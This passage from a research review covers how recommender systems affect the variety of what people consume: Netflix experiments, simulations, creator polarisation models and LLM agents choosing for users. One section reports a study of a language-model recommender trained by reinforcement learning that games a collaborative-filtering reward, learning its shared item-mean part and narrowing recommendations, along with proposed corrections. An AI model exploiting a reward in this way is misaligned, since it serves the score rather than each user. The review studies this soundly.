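Matrix factorisation, a personalised method, avoids two thirds of the engagement loss that comes with showing everyone the popular titles, yet viewing is nearly as concentrated as with no personalisation. A service can therefore benefit from tailoring its recommendations to each user while most of its viewing still goes to a narrow set of titles. The comparison is a little unfair to matrix factorisation because the researchers used a plain, untuned version. The results also come from simulations, although the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a real experiment in which Netflix changed how prominently it showed some titles.

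Aridor and colleagues studied an experiment in which Netflix, for sixty days in early 2025, gave some of 8.6 million subscribers a frozen version of its recommender and gave the others every improvement as it came out. The improvements lowered the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% and that of plays by 1.2%, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%. The gains went mainly to moderately popular titles, those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of plays, while the figures for the bottom half of the catalogue barely changed. The shrinkage model predicts this pattern if the system gets better at reading weak signals, since moderately popular titles have enough viewers for the improvement to matter. The experiment tested many changes together, so it can't show that better inference was the cause, but Netflix hadn't designed any of the changes to favour less popular titles.

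The number of thumbs-ups rose by 0.57%. The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs did not clearly change, but the share of watched titles that got a thumbs-up fell slightly. The researchers suggest that people watched extra titles that they liked a little less than the ones they would have watched anyway. The better recommender would therefore have scored slightly lower on average approval per title watched.

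### When the score becomes a reward

In these examples, the system predicts each user's response and shows the item with the best predicted response. Generative recommenders are instead language models that take a user's history and generate an identifier for the next item.

Ordinary training already gives recommenders built on language models some bias towards popular items. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) traces this to tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. Tokens that belong mainly to rare items seldom appear in the correct answer, so training mostly pushes their probabilities down. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) warns that a model trained on real reading logs can memorise how concentrated reading is on popular articles. It also cites a film task in which a general-purpose language model favoured popular titles less than conventional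 recommenders did.

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train an LLM recommender further by reinforcement learning. The reward was a personalised score from a collaborative-filtering model. In principle this should be enough to preserve variety, because the reward depends on who the user is.

The researchers used public Amazon data from two product categories, Beauty (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and Sports and Outdoors (19,679 test users and 10,052 items). They held back each user's last item as the test. The recommender was a language model with half a billion parameters, which they first trained to predict the next item from a user's history. The main version identified each item by a Semantic ID, a short code derived from its description, while another version used an Atomic ID, a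 single token unique to the item.

The scorer was SASRec, a collaborative-filtering model that reads the sequence of items in a user's history. The researchers trained it, froze it, and used its scores as the reward for 400 steps of GRPO. They measured variety by the number of distinct first-ranked items, and accuracy by the hit rate, the share of users whose held-back item appeared in their top ten.

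To find out which part of the score mattered, Li and colleagues split it in two:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i).$$

$m(i)$ is the item mean, which they estimated by averaging item $i$'s score over 4,000 users' histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the remainder, which is specific to the user. They then trained separate recommenders on the whole score, the item mean alone and the remainder alone. These are the results with Semantic IDs, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

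| | Beauty: distinct first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Whole score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item mean alone | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Item mean removed | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Item mean removed, remainder standardised | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
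| Scorer ranking the catalogue directly | 3,407 | 6.95% | 1,356 | 3.81% |

On Beauty, training on the whole score cut the number of distinct first-ranked items by more than a third but hardly changed the hit rate, so a developer who watched only the hit rate wouldn't have noticed the loss. On Sports, the number fell by 80%, and the hit rate fell too. With Atomic IDs, the number also fell, from 857 to 544 on Beauty and from 463 to 168 on Sports.

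Reinforcement learning in general doesn't seem to cause the loss of variety. When the rewards were random numbers, the number of distinct first-ranked items stayed within 21 of where it started in every setting. Rewarding the model for naming the user's actual next item raised the number to 1,659 on Beauty and lowered it only slightly on Sports, to 788.

The scorer also had enough information about individual users to personalise its rankings. When it ranked the catalogue directly on Beauty, it put 3,407 different items first across users. Its hit rate was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every user got the same list, ranked by item means.

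Since the scorer's favourite differs so much between users, a recommender that fully maximised the score for each user would also be varied. The narrowing therefore comes from what the recommender learns from the reward, and falls short of the best possible solution. This is probably because the item mean pushes the model in the same direction for every user, while the remainder pushes it in different directions. The shared part may be much easier for a small model to learn. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but their results give little reason to expect that stronger training on the same reward would restore the variety. With Atomic IDs, roughly tripling the learning rate cut the number on Beauty from 544 to 482.

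A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy also didn't help much. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports. Even the larger coefficient is tiny compared with ordinary differences in score, so the penalty barely changes the optimum.

### Taking the item mean out of the reward

The simpler of the two corrections that Li and colleagues propose is centring, which subtracts the estimated item mean from every score. In the film example, the comedy's approval is 0.75 in every group, so its centred reward is zero for everyone. For a crime fan, the crime film's centred reward is 0.95 − 0.535 = 0.415, so it ranks first by a wide margin.

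Centring also removes the caution that was right for users the service doesn't know. If the service knows nothing about a user, all four films have an expected centred reward of zero, so the comedy has no advantage over the horror film. The horror film ranks first once the service estimates a more than 25% chance that the user is a horror fan, when the threshold should be 73%. At 25%, the user would approve of the horror film only about 39% of the time. Centring therefore changes the objective, and can lower average approval where the service's information is poor.

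Standardisation goes one step further. It divides the centred score $\varepsilon(u,i)$ by $d_i$, the standard deviation of item $i$'s scores across users, or by a fixed floor $d_0$ if that is larger:

$$\text{standardised reward} = \frac{\varepsilon(u,i)}{\max(d_i, d_0)}.$$

The floor prevents very large rewards for items whose scores hardly vary. Without standardising, an item whose scores vary widely between users can earn a larger centred reward than an item with steadier scores. This seems to have mattered on Sports, where the recommender trained on centred scores still favoured items with widely varying scores. Standardising reduced this tendency, and the number of distinct first-ranked items rose from 699 to 1,652, almost twice the number before reinforcement learning.

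Neither correction always restored the original variety. With Atomic IDs on Sports, the recommender started with 463 distinct first-ranked items. Training on the whole score left 168, centring left 266 and standardisation left 366. The item mean clearly contributes to the narrowing, but the experiments can't show how much it contributes alone.

Developers can also remove only part of the item mean. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, removing half of it gave 1,349 distinct first-ranked items and a hit rate of 8.50%, so the model kept about as much variety as it had before reinforcement learning and almost exactly the same accuracy. Removing all of it added nearly 500 items but lowered the hit rate to 8.13%. On Sports, removing half gave 364 items and a hit rate of 4.56%, both higher than with the whole score. Doubling the item mean instead left only 358 items on Beauty and 46 on Sports.

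Subtracting a penalty based on an item's popularity also helped, but less than either correction did. At the stronger of two settings, it gave 1,377 distinct first-ranked items on Beauty and 349 on Sports. Popularity is only partly related to the item mean. The logarithm of an item's interaction count explained 38% of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

### Who gains and who loses accuracy

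The overall hit rate doesn't show how results shifted between users. Li and colleagues looked separately at users whose held-back item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the catalogue for popularity. Training on the whole score cut the hit rate for these users by 9% to 56% across the four combinations of product and identifier. On Beauty with Semantic IDs it fell from 3.46% to 3.15%, and on Sports from 1.23% to 0.54%.

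Standardisation raised those figures to 4.01% and 1.49%, both higher than before reinforcement learning. But on Beauty it lowered the hit rate for users whose next item was among the most popular, from 15.56% with the whole score to 14.16%, because the broadly liked items were right for many of those users.

On Beauty with Semantic IDs, both corrections reduced overall accuracy a little. With centring, it was about 0.3 percentage points lower than with the whole score, a statistically significant difference in all three training runs. In the other three settings, centring was more accurate than the whole score. Simply rewarding the actual next item gave a higher hit rate than either correction in three of the four settings, including 8.76% on Beauty with Semantic IDs. With Semantic IDs, the researchers trained that version at a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The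 corrections are useful to a developer who has a reason to use a collaborative score as the reward, but the experiment doesn't show that such a score is the best reward.

The narrowing persisted when the researchers changed the scorer or the language model. They tested four scorers in each of the four settings. Training on the whole score reduced the number of distinct first-ranked items in all 16 cases, and both corrections raised it again in every case. Two somewhat larger language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, also narrowed on Beauty, by 41% and 23%, even though their hit rates rose.

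Even these models are very small by current standards, and a larger one might learn more of the personal part of the score. The tests were also entirely offline, using records of past choices. The hit rate doesn't count a recommendation as a hit if the user would have loved the item but never came across it, and those past choices depended partly on what Amazon had shown people. The scorer stayed frozen throughout, whereas a live service would keep retraining it on the choices people made from the narrower recommendations.

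## Does variety fall on real platforms, and does it keep falling?

Field experiments have had mixed results on whether recommendations reduce variety. On Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations narrowed what each person listened to but spread listening over a wider range of podcasts overall, while an experiment at an online retailer found the opposite pattern. Most of the evidence on whether variety keeps falling comes from simulations, whose results depend on the algorithm, the catalogue and the researchers' assumptions about people.

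### Experiments on real users

In a field experiment, a platform randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of its recommender, then compares what the two groups consume. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is probably due to the recommender rather than to the kind of people who follow recommendations.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report the Spotify experiment in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020). The recommendations appeared on a shelf called "Podcasts to try", which stayed in the second slot of the app's home screen throughout. The researchers grouped streams by the part of the app that led to them, since a shelf can change what people play elsewhere.

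Lee and Hosanagar (2018) ran a randomised experiment at an online retailer. According to the summary in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, collaborative filtering led individual shoppers to buy a wider range of products but reduced the variety of purchases across the whole shop. In the Netflix experiment that Aridor and colleagues studied, improvements to the recommender made plays slightly less concentrated.

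The findings probably disagree partly because the recommendations replaced different things. Without a recommender, shoppers mostly buy products they already know or can think to search for, and these differ from person to person. A recommender can show each shopper something new to them while showing many shoppers the same thing. But if a service already shows everyone the same hits, personalising the list is likely to increase variety across people. Netflix compared two versions of a system that was already personalised, so a small effect isn't surprising.

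Fleder and Hosanagar described the retail pattern early, in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* summarises it, recommendations can lead individuals to explore more while concentrating demand overall. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dora each buy four packets of tea a month, and each always buys a kind that none of the others buys. The shop then recommends Dora's tea to the other three, who switch to it for half of their purchases. Each of the three now buys two kinds of tea instead of one, but Dora's tea has risen from 4 of the 16 packets sold to 10.

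| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of teas per shopper | 1 | 1.75 |
| Share of sales going to Dora's tea | 25% | 62.5% |
| Concentration of sales (HHI) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Average overlap between shoppers | 0 | 0.42 |

Three of the four shoppers now drink a wider range of tea, and nobody's range has narrowed. But one tea makes up most of the sales, and any two shoppers now have at least one tea in common, where before they had none. The Spotify result is closer to the case of the service that learned its four users' tastes and gave each of them a single genre.

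Summaries of this research can miss the difference between variety for each person and variety across a service. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* lists the Spotify experiment among the studies in which recommendations narrowed people's choices, along with Wang and colleagues' field experiment on customer search (2024) and Anderson and colleagues' study of Spotify listening (2020). That is accurate for individual podcast listeners but leaves out the rise in variety across the service.

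Such experiments are also poorly suited to showing a gradual decline, because they compare two groups over the same few weeks or months. If the platform trains one model on the choices of both groups, any narrowing this causes will affect both, and comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated users to study the long run.

### One turn of the feedback loop

Suppose a service adds two documentaries, and half of all users would approve of each. It shows each one to ten people. By luck, six approve of the first and four approve of the second, so the service estimates their approval rates at 60% and 40%.

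The service shows the first documentary to the next hundred people, and fifty of them approve. After retraining, its estimate for the first documentary is 56 out of 110, or 51%, which is about right. Its estimate for the second is still 40%, because nobody has seen it since. More retraining won't correct the error as long as the system keeps showing only the documentary with the higher estimate. If the service counts approvals without dividing by showings, the gap is even wider, with 56 approvals for the first and 4 for the second, though people like them equally well.

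A recommender treats people's choices as evidence of their tastes, although the choices also depend on what it showed them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In an influential early simulation, they tested how much repeated retraining on such data matters.

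Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived in every round. Users knew almost exactly how much they would like an item before choosing it, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. The model multiplied a user's liking for the item in position $n$ by $n^{-0.8}$, and the user chose the item with the highest product. A user would therefore have to like the tenth item more than six times as much as the first to choose it instead. Nobody could choose the same item twice.

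Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that used everyone's true tastes. They paired each user with the user whom the system rated as most similar and measured the overlap of the two histories. Because people with similar tastes should end up choosing some of the same things, the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, which left only the convergence that the users' tastes didn't justify.

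When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders in every round from the tenth to the hundredth, all four made users more alike than ideal, and the excess kept growing without making users better off. Among randomly paired users, recommending the most popular items caused the most convergence and content-based recommendation caused the least, with matrix factorisation and recommendation through friends in between.

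The users whom the recommenders served worst were generally those who had become most similar to their neighbours. This fits the idea that the system was pushing people with unusual tastes towards choices that suited others better, though a correlation can't establish it. Matrix factorisation and content-based recommendation had comparable effects on the overlap between users' choices, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items.

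In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for what the system had shown users reduced convergence and made users better off. So at least some of the damage came from how the recommenders learned from their data, and designers might be able to avoid that part.

### The algorithm and the catalogue matter

Later simulations show that convergence isn't inevitable, even with repeated retraining. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years, retraining the recommender every month. Its items were 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, so it didn't measure variety between brands. The researchers varied the adoption rate, the probability that a simulated shopper picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

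With LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between customers and their purchases, average overlap between customers was up to 110% higher than without recommendations. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and purchases of everything else stopped growing. With NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, overlap was up to 33% lower than without recommendations. At an adoption rate of 80%, overlap rose steadily over the two years with LightGCN and stayed flat with NeuMF.

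Accuracy alone can't explain which recommenders made people more alike. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, reduced overlap. But ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends products people tend to buy alongside the user's earlier purchases, also reduced overlap slightly, even though it was less accurate than LightGCN.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same researchers, repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and two datasets, one again from Amazon (1,021 customers and 1,448 items) and one from the music service Last.fm (366 listeners and 9,254 artists). On Amazon, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users when adoption went from zero to 100%. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender, ItemKNN, lowered overlap a little.

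The researchers attribute much of this difference to the size of the catalogue relative to the data. Last.fm has thousands of artists, and its listeners already seldom overlap. Popular artists also gained almost no new listeners in the simulation, because their extra plays came from people who already liked them. On Amazon, popular products gained new buyers while less popular ones lost buyers. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption.

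Even the ranking of algorithms differs between simulations. In the 2025 simulation, SpectralCF and a form of matrix factorisation called BPR made Amazon customers only moderately more alike. The 2026 simulation used a different selection of customers and years from the same source, and there they were two of the three algorithms that more than doubled overlap. A finding that one algorithm preserves variety may therefore not hold for another service, or even for other customers of the same service.

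In their fifteen-round simulation, Yang and colleagues used a language model to play 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys. They compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

| | Office products: overlap in last round | Toys: overlap in last round | Toys: Gini in first round | Toys: Gini in last round |
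|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. On toys, OneRec's overlap peaked at 0.103 in the fourth round and then fell part of the way back, but it still ended as the highest of the four recommenders. Both generative recommenders also concentrated their recommendations on relatively few toys from the start, whereas the conventional ones became concentrated over time.

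Concentration generally rose for all four recommenders in both categories. For office products, the Gini coefficients ended between 0.966 and 0.993. A system would have a coefficient of 0.993 if it divided all its showings equally among about 17 of the 2,420 products.

A generative recommender produces a code for each product it recommends, and the first part of the code selects a broad region of the catalogue. When TIGER recommended office products, the ten most common first parts accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The variety of first parts, measured by entropy, fell by 54%, compared with only 13% for last parts. TIGER kept recommending different products, but from a shrinking number of regions.

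The loss of variety also depended on how the researchers built the codes. On office products, TIGER lost more variety with codes built from purchase data than with codes built from product descriptions, perhaps because purchase data places popular products close together. For OneRec on toys, codes from purchase data preserved more of the variety in the later parts of the code. At the end of the toy simulation, the largest version of OneRec, with three billion parameters, was still using 233 of the 256 possible values for the last part, compared with 70 for a version one sixth of its size. Size made less difference on office products.

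### Does variety for one person keep falling?

In both Amazon simulations, each shopper's purchases usually ended up more varied, by the researchers' measure, when shoppers followed more recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* argues that this is misleading. When the researchers held the rate of following recommendations fixed and tracked shoppers from month to month, individual variety fell throughout the two years. Shoppers who relied on recommendations started with more varied purchases, but these then narrowed much as everyone else's did.

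This doesn't show that the recommender caused the decline, because the paper reports the fall at every adoption rate it tested, including zero, where the simulated shoppers ignored recommendations completely. When shoppers choose independently in this model, 40% of their options are items they have often bought before and another 40% are items popular with everyone, so habits can strengthen themselves without an algorithm.

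The measure is also a problem. It is a Gini coefficient over the products a person has bought at least once, so it shows how evenly purchases are spread and ignores how many products there are. A shopper who has bought coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, which counts as perfectly varied. Someone who only ever buys coffee also scores 0. If the first shopper then tries honey once, their score rises to 0.24, which counts as a loss of variety. Some of the reported decline could therefore come from shoppers adding products they buy only once or twice.

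The paper reports a related difficulty with the Last.fm results. SpectralCF made individual listening look more varied, but listeners were mostly dividing their time differently among artists they already played.

The measures across people show more clearly whether variety keeps falling. Concentration rose in both datasets over the two years, but more and more slowly, as if approaching a limit. Overlap between users rose in a similar way on Amazon but barely changed on Last.fm.

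People's tastes may also change in response to what they see, which these purchase simulations represent only crudely. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled a person who comes to like recommended content a little more than before. The recommender gives each item a score $s$ for that person and predicts a chance of approval of $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For items with a positive score, the person's true chance of approval is

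$$\sigma(s) + \gamma\,(1-\sigma(s))\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how easily the person's tastes shift. The second term is the drift. It is small for items that the person feels indifferent about, grows for items the person moderately likes, and shrinks again for established favourites.

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the system predicts 62% approval for a crime film with a score of 0.5, but the person approves 73% of the time. The system learns from this and raises the score. By the time the score reaches 1, the system predicts 73%, but the person's approval rate has drifted up to 80%. For items with negative scores, approval drifts down instead, to below what the system predicts.

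Kalimeris and colleagues proved that a recommender and its user never settle into a stable balance. If the items are varied enough, the only balance point is one where the system scores every item at zero, and any initial leaning moves it away from that point. The system's estimates then grow stronger at every step, on average. Because the system is more likely to show items it scores higher, the person sees more and more of what they already leaned towards.

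The proof allows for slow narrowing. At a score of 2, the gap between prediction and truth is only about 0.3 percentage points, so further changes are slow. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a person's approval always exceeds the prediction for any item they lean towards, which doesn't hold for people who tire of crime films after the tenth one.

A large experiment at Facebook gives some indirect evidence. When the company's video recommender showed people less potentially objectionable content, engagement rose by up to 2%. This suggests giving people more of what they respond to isn't always good, even for engagement. But the experiment tested a remedy for only one kind of content, and the rise in engagement doesn't show that anybody's tastes had drifted.

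### When creators respond

So far the catalogue has consisted of items that don't change in response to recommendations. On a video platform, though, creators see which of their videos do well and make more like them. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users and creators who both adapt.

In their model, each user's taste and each creator's style is a direction in a space with several dimensions. The inner product of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The platform shows creator $i$ to user $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\, u_j \cdot v_i}$, where $u_j$ is the user's taste, $v_i$ is the creator's style and $\beta$ is how strongly the platform favours a good match.

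After each recommendation, a user's taste moves towards the creator's style if the two already match somewhat, and away from it if they clash. Each creator then moves towards the audience members who liked the work and away from those who didn't.

Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator has some minimum chance of being shown to every user, and neither users nor creators adapt too fast, variety eventually collapses. Everyone ends up either in one group with the same taste or in two groups with exactly opposite tastes. This holds for almost any starting point and any number of dimensions.

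The proof shows that from almost every situation, some finite sequence of recommendations would lead to collapse. Since every recommendation in the sequence has a positive probability, the whole sequence does too, although that probability may be tiny. The platform keeps running, so such a sequence will eventually happen, and once the groups have formed they never break up. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

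This result casts doubt on two common ways of increasing variety. Some platforms show a small share of videos at random, and others add a bonus for showing something different from what the user has recently seen. Both methods give every creator some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies. Spreading recommendations more evenly also gives creators more similar audiences, and creators who adapt to similar audiences become more alike.

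Top-k truncation, which shows each user only the $k$ creators who match that user best, did better, even though it seems less friendly to variety. Lin and colleagues simulated 50 creators and 100 users in ten dimensions for 1,000 steps, and repeated this 100 times. These are the average results with $\beta = 1$.

| Creators available to each user | Tendency to polarisation | Average distance between creators | Variety of one user's recommendations | Match with the user's taste |
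|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The tendency to polarisation is the average absolute value of the inner product between creators. It is 1 when all creators are identical or exactly opposite. Fifty creators with randomly chosen styles would score about 0.27, so the strictest version of the rule left creators about as varied as they started. With a small $k$, creators have different audiences, so they develop in different directions.

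The average distance between creators, a common measure of diversity, can be misleading here. Two equal groups with opposite styles have an average distance of about 1.02, because about half of the pairs are 2 apart and the rest are 0 apart. With groups of 45 and 5, the average falls to about 0.37, although there are still two styles. This is probably why the measure got worse when the platform limited users to 25 creators, even though polarisation fell slightly. On film data from MovieLens, a stronger bonus for varied recommendations increased both the average distance and polarisation.

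The variety of one user's recommendations is also a misleading measure, because it was highest in the most polarised case. With two opposite groups and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives each user their own group's content 88% of the time and the opposite group's content 12% of the time. This mix produces the 0.42 in the table, even though each user sees only two kinds of content and dislikes one of them.

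Truncation has a serious drawback, however. With ten or fewer creators available, the variety of each user's recommendations fell to practically zero. The platform as a whole kept many styles, but each person saw only one of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. A platform that wants to introduce people to unfamiliar things couldn't adopt the rule as it is.

The rule also isn't guaranteed to work. The theory shows that up to $n/k$ (rounded down) separate groups of creators can persist with truncation, where $n$ is the number of creators, but not that these groups will form. In the simulations, a similar rule that excluded only creators the user would dislike still led to severe polarisation, while a much stricter cutoff worked better.

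Real creators also have options that the model leaves out, such as joining or leaving the platform. Simulated creators respond to how much their current audience likes them, without considering its size. A real creator who is paid by the view might move towards the biggest group or look for a style that nobody else offers. Lin and colleagues found that polarisation was weaker when parts of users' tastes stayed fixed, and suggest that this may be one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

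### What simulated users can't do

The simulations differ in how people choose and whether their tastes can change.

| | How people choose | What happens to their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | One item per round, with a strong pull towards the top of the list | Stay fixed |
| *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* | Follow recommendations at a fixed rate, otherwise choose mostly popular or familiar items | Follow from past purchases and popularity |
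| Yang and colleagues | A language model picks one of five products | The language model updates them every five rounds |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Approve or disapprove of one item at a time | Grow stronger in the direction they already lean |
| Lin and colleagues | Receive one creator at a time | Move towards liked creators and away from disliked ones |

None of these simulated users can leave. A bored user of a real service may close the app or cancel a subscription, and the company would see this in the retention measures it uses to judge its recommender. The two simulations built on purchase histories take the number of purchases per day from the historical data, so simulated shoppers buy just as much when the recommendations are poor.

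The fixed adoption rate has a similar effect. A shopper with an adoption rate of 80% follows LightGCN's list of 20 popular categories as often as NeuMF's more accurate one. Real shoppers would probably ignore a list that kept offering them things they didn't want, which would weaken the feedback loop. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that its shoppers don't respond to prices, have no brand loyalty and don't seek novelty.

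Chaney and colleagues may understate the harm because they assume that an item's value doesn't depend on what else the person has consumed. A tenth similar film is probably worth less than the first, and they expect a more realistic model to show larger losses.

The results of a simulation can depend on how its users are assumed to behave. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites Zeng, Fang and Si (2020), who found that predictions of diversity differed significantly depending on how rationally the simulated users behaved. Using language models to simulate users doesn't remove this difficulty. Yang and colleagues didn't check their simulated shoppers against real ones, and they ran each setup only once. They recommend using their results to compare recommenders under the same conditions and warn against treating them as estimates of how much narrowing occurs on real platforms.

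## Do language-model assistants recommend the same things to everyone?

Language-model assistants favour popular items when they have no information about the user, and models from different companies often give similar answers. Giving an assistant information about the user can remove the bias towards popular items, but it can also narrow the range of recommendations that user gets.

### Choosing between pages people already follow

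*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of assistants choosing on people's behalf. The first used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that collected personality tests and profiles from consenting users between 2007 and 2012. For each of 1,000 US users, the researchers drew 100 pages that the user followed, such as pages for singers, newspapers and hobbies. They grouped the pages into 50 pairs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose one from each pair.

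The researchers gave a generic agent only the names of the two pages. They gave a personalised agent the names plus the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

Chosen pages counted as more distinctive if fewer people in the dataset followed them. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. Topical variety was measured by the entropy over categories such as music and sport. Both agents reduced distinctiveness and topical variety. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness more (d = 0.21 against 0.08), while the personalised agent reduced topical variety more (d = 0.31 against 0.21). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8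 is large.

A third measure was how much the typical personality of a page's followers varied across the chosen pages. The personalised agent reduced this variation slightly (d = 0.09), while the generic agent increased it (d = 0.12).

These effects are small partly because the design limits how far variety can fall. Suppose 60 of Ana's 100 pages are about music and 40 are about sport. An agent that always chose music when it could would still choose sport in about 16% of pairs, because both pages in those pairs would be about sport. Entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.63 bits but couldn't reach zero. An assistant that chose from everything on Facebook wouldn't have this limit.

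The random baseline is a weakness, however, because it preserves the mix of pages that each user followed but doesn't record anyone choosing between two pages. People who had to choose might also lean towards the more famous page, in which case the agents would be no more conventional than their users. The data also came from heavy users, who followed at least 110 pages and had posted at least 100 status updates. The researchers discarded about 16% of the pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name one of the two pages.

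### Films, books and podcasts

The second study has a better baseline, because people did the same task as the agents. Matz and colleagues had 348 participants browse catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and choose 10 to 15 items from each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues.

The generic agent again knew nothing about the person. The main personalised agent got a 20-line profile based on the person's messages to ChatGPT. Other versions got the items the person had just chosen and had to add new ones, or got both those items and the profile. Each version picked its items all at once or one at a time.

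The table compares the agents with the participants. A positive d means the agent's picks were more distinctive or more varied than the person's own. The last column measures how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed from each other.

| | Distinctiveness | Topical variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Generic, one at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
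| Profile, all at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Profile, one at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Past choices, all at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Past choices, one at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Both, all at once | +0.69 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Both, one at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| Random picks | +0.98 | +0.41 | +0.50 |

The generic agent's picks were far more popular than people's own, but the agent with a profile chose less popular items than people did. That doesn't fit the paper's subtitle, "The Use of AI Agents Reduces the Distinctiveness and Diversity of People's Choices". In the main comparison, where the agents picked everything at once, neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and diversity. The generic agent's lists were less distinctive but more varied than people's, and the profile agent's were more distinctive and slightly less varied on one of the two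 measures.

The catalogue may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately mixed famous titles with obscure ones and gave the agent a description of each. People probably tend to pick films they have heard of, whereas the model could match a profile to any film's description. A chatbot that has to generate titles without a catalogue might suggest more famous ones.

Less popular picks aren't necessarily better matches. Random picks were the most distinctive, and the study didn't test whether participants would have enjoyed the agents' picks. Participants with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks. The main exception was with the agent that saw participants' past choices and picked everything at once, and its picks were slightly more popular than the participants' own.

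A high distinctiveness score also doesn't show that recommendations varied from person to person. An agent that gave all 348 participants the same twelve obscure films would score as highly distinctive. To find out whether the profile agent recommended different films to different people, the researchers would need to measure how much its lists overlapped.

Choosing films one at a time usually reduced variety, sometimes by a lot. An agent that picks twelve films together can balance the list, but the generic agent couldn't see its earlier picks when it chose the next one. The agent with past choices could, because each pick was added to its history before the next. Its topical variety fell the most, in a feedback loop that involved no retraining. The paper also claims that these two conditions amplify the loss of distinctiveness, but the results are mixed, and the agent with past choices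 was more distinctive when it chose one at a time.

People's choices barely changed when ChatGPT only changed the order in which they saw a catalogue. Participants saw the items in random order, in an order ChatGPT considered generally appealing, or in an order it had personalised for them. The only significant difference was that people chose slightly more popular items with the personalised order than with the random one. Participants could still choose from all 150 items, though, so the result may not hold when a chatbot names only three films.

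### Do different models give the same answer?

Both studies used OpenAI models. If each company's assistant tended to recommend a different set of things, people who used different assistants would still get different recommendations.

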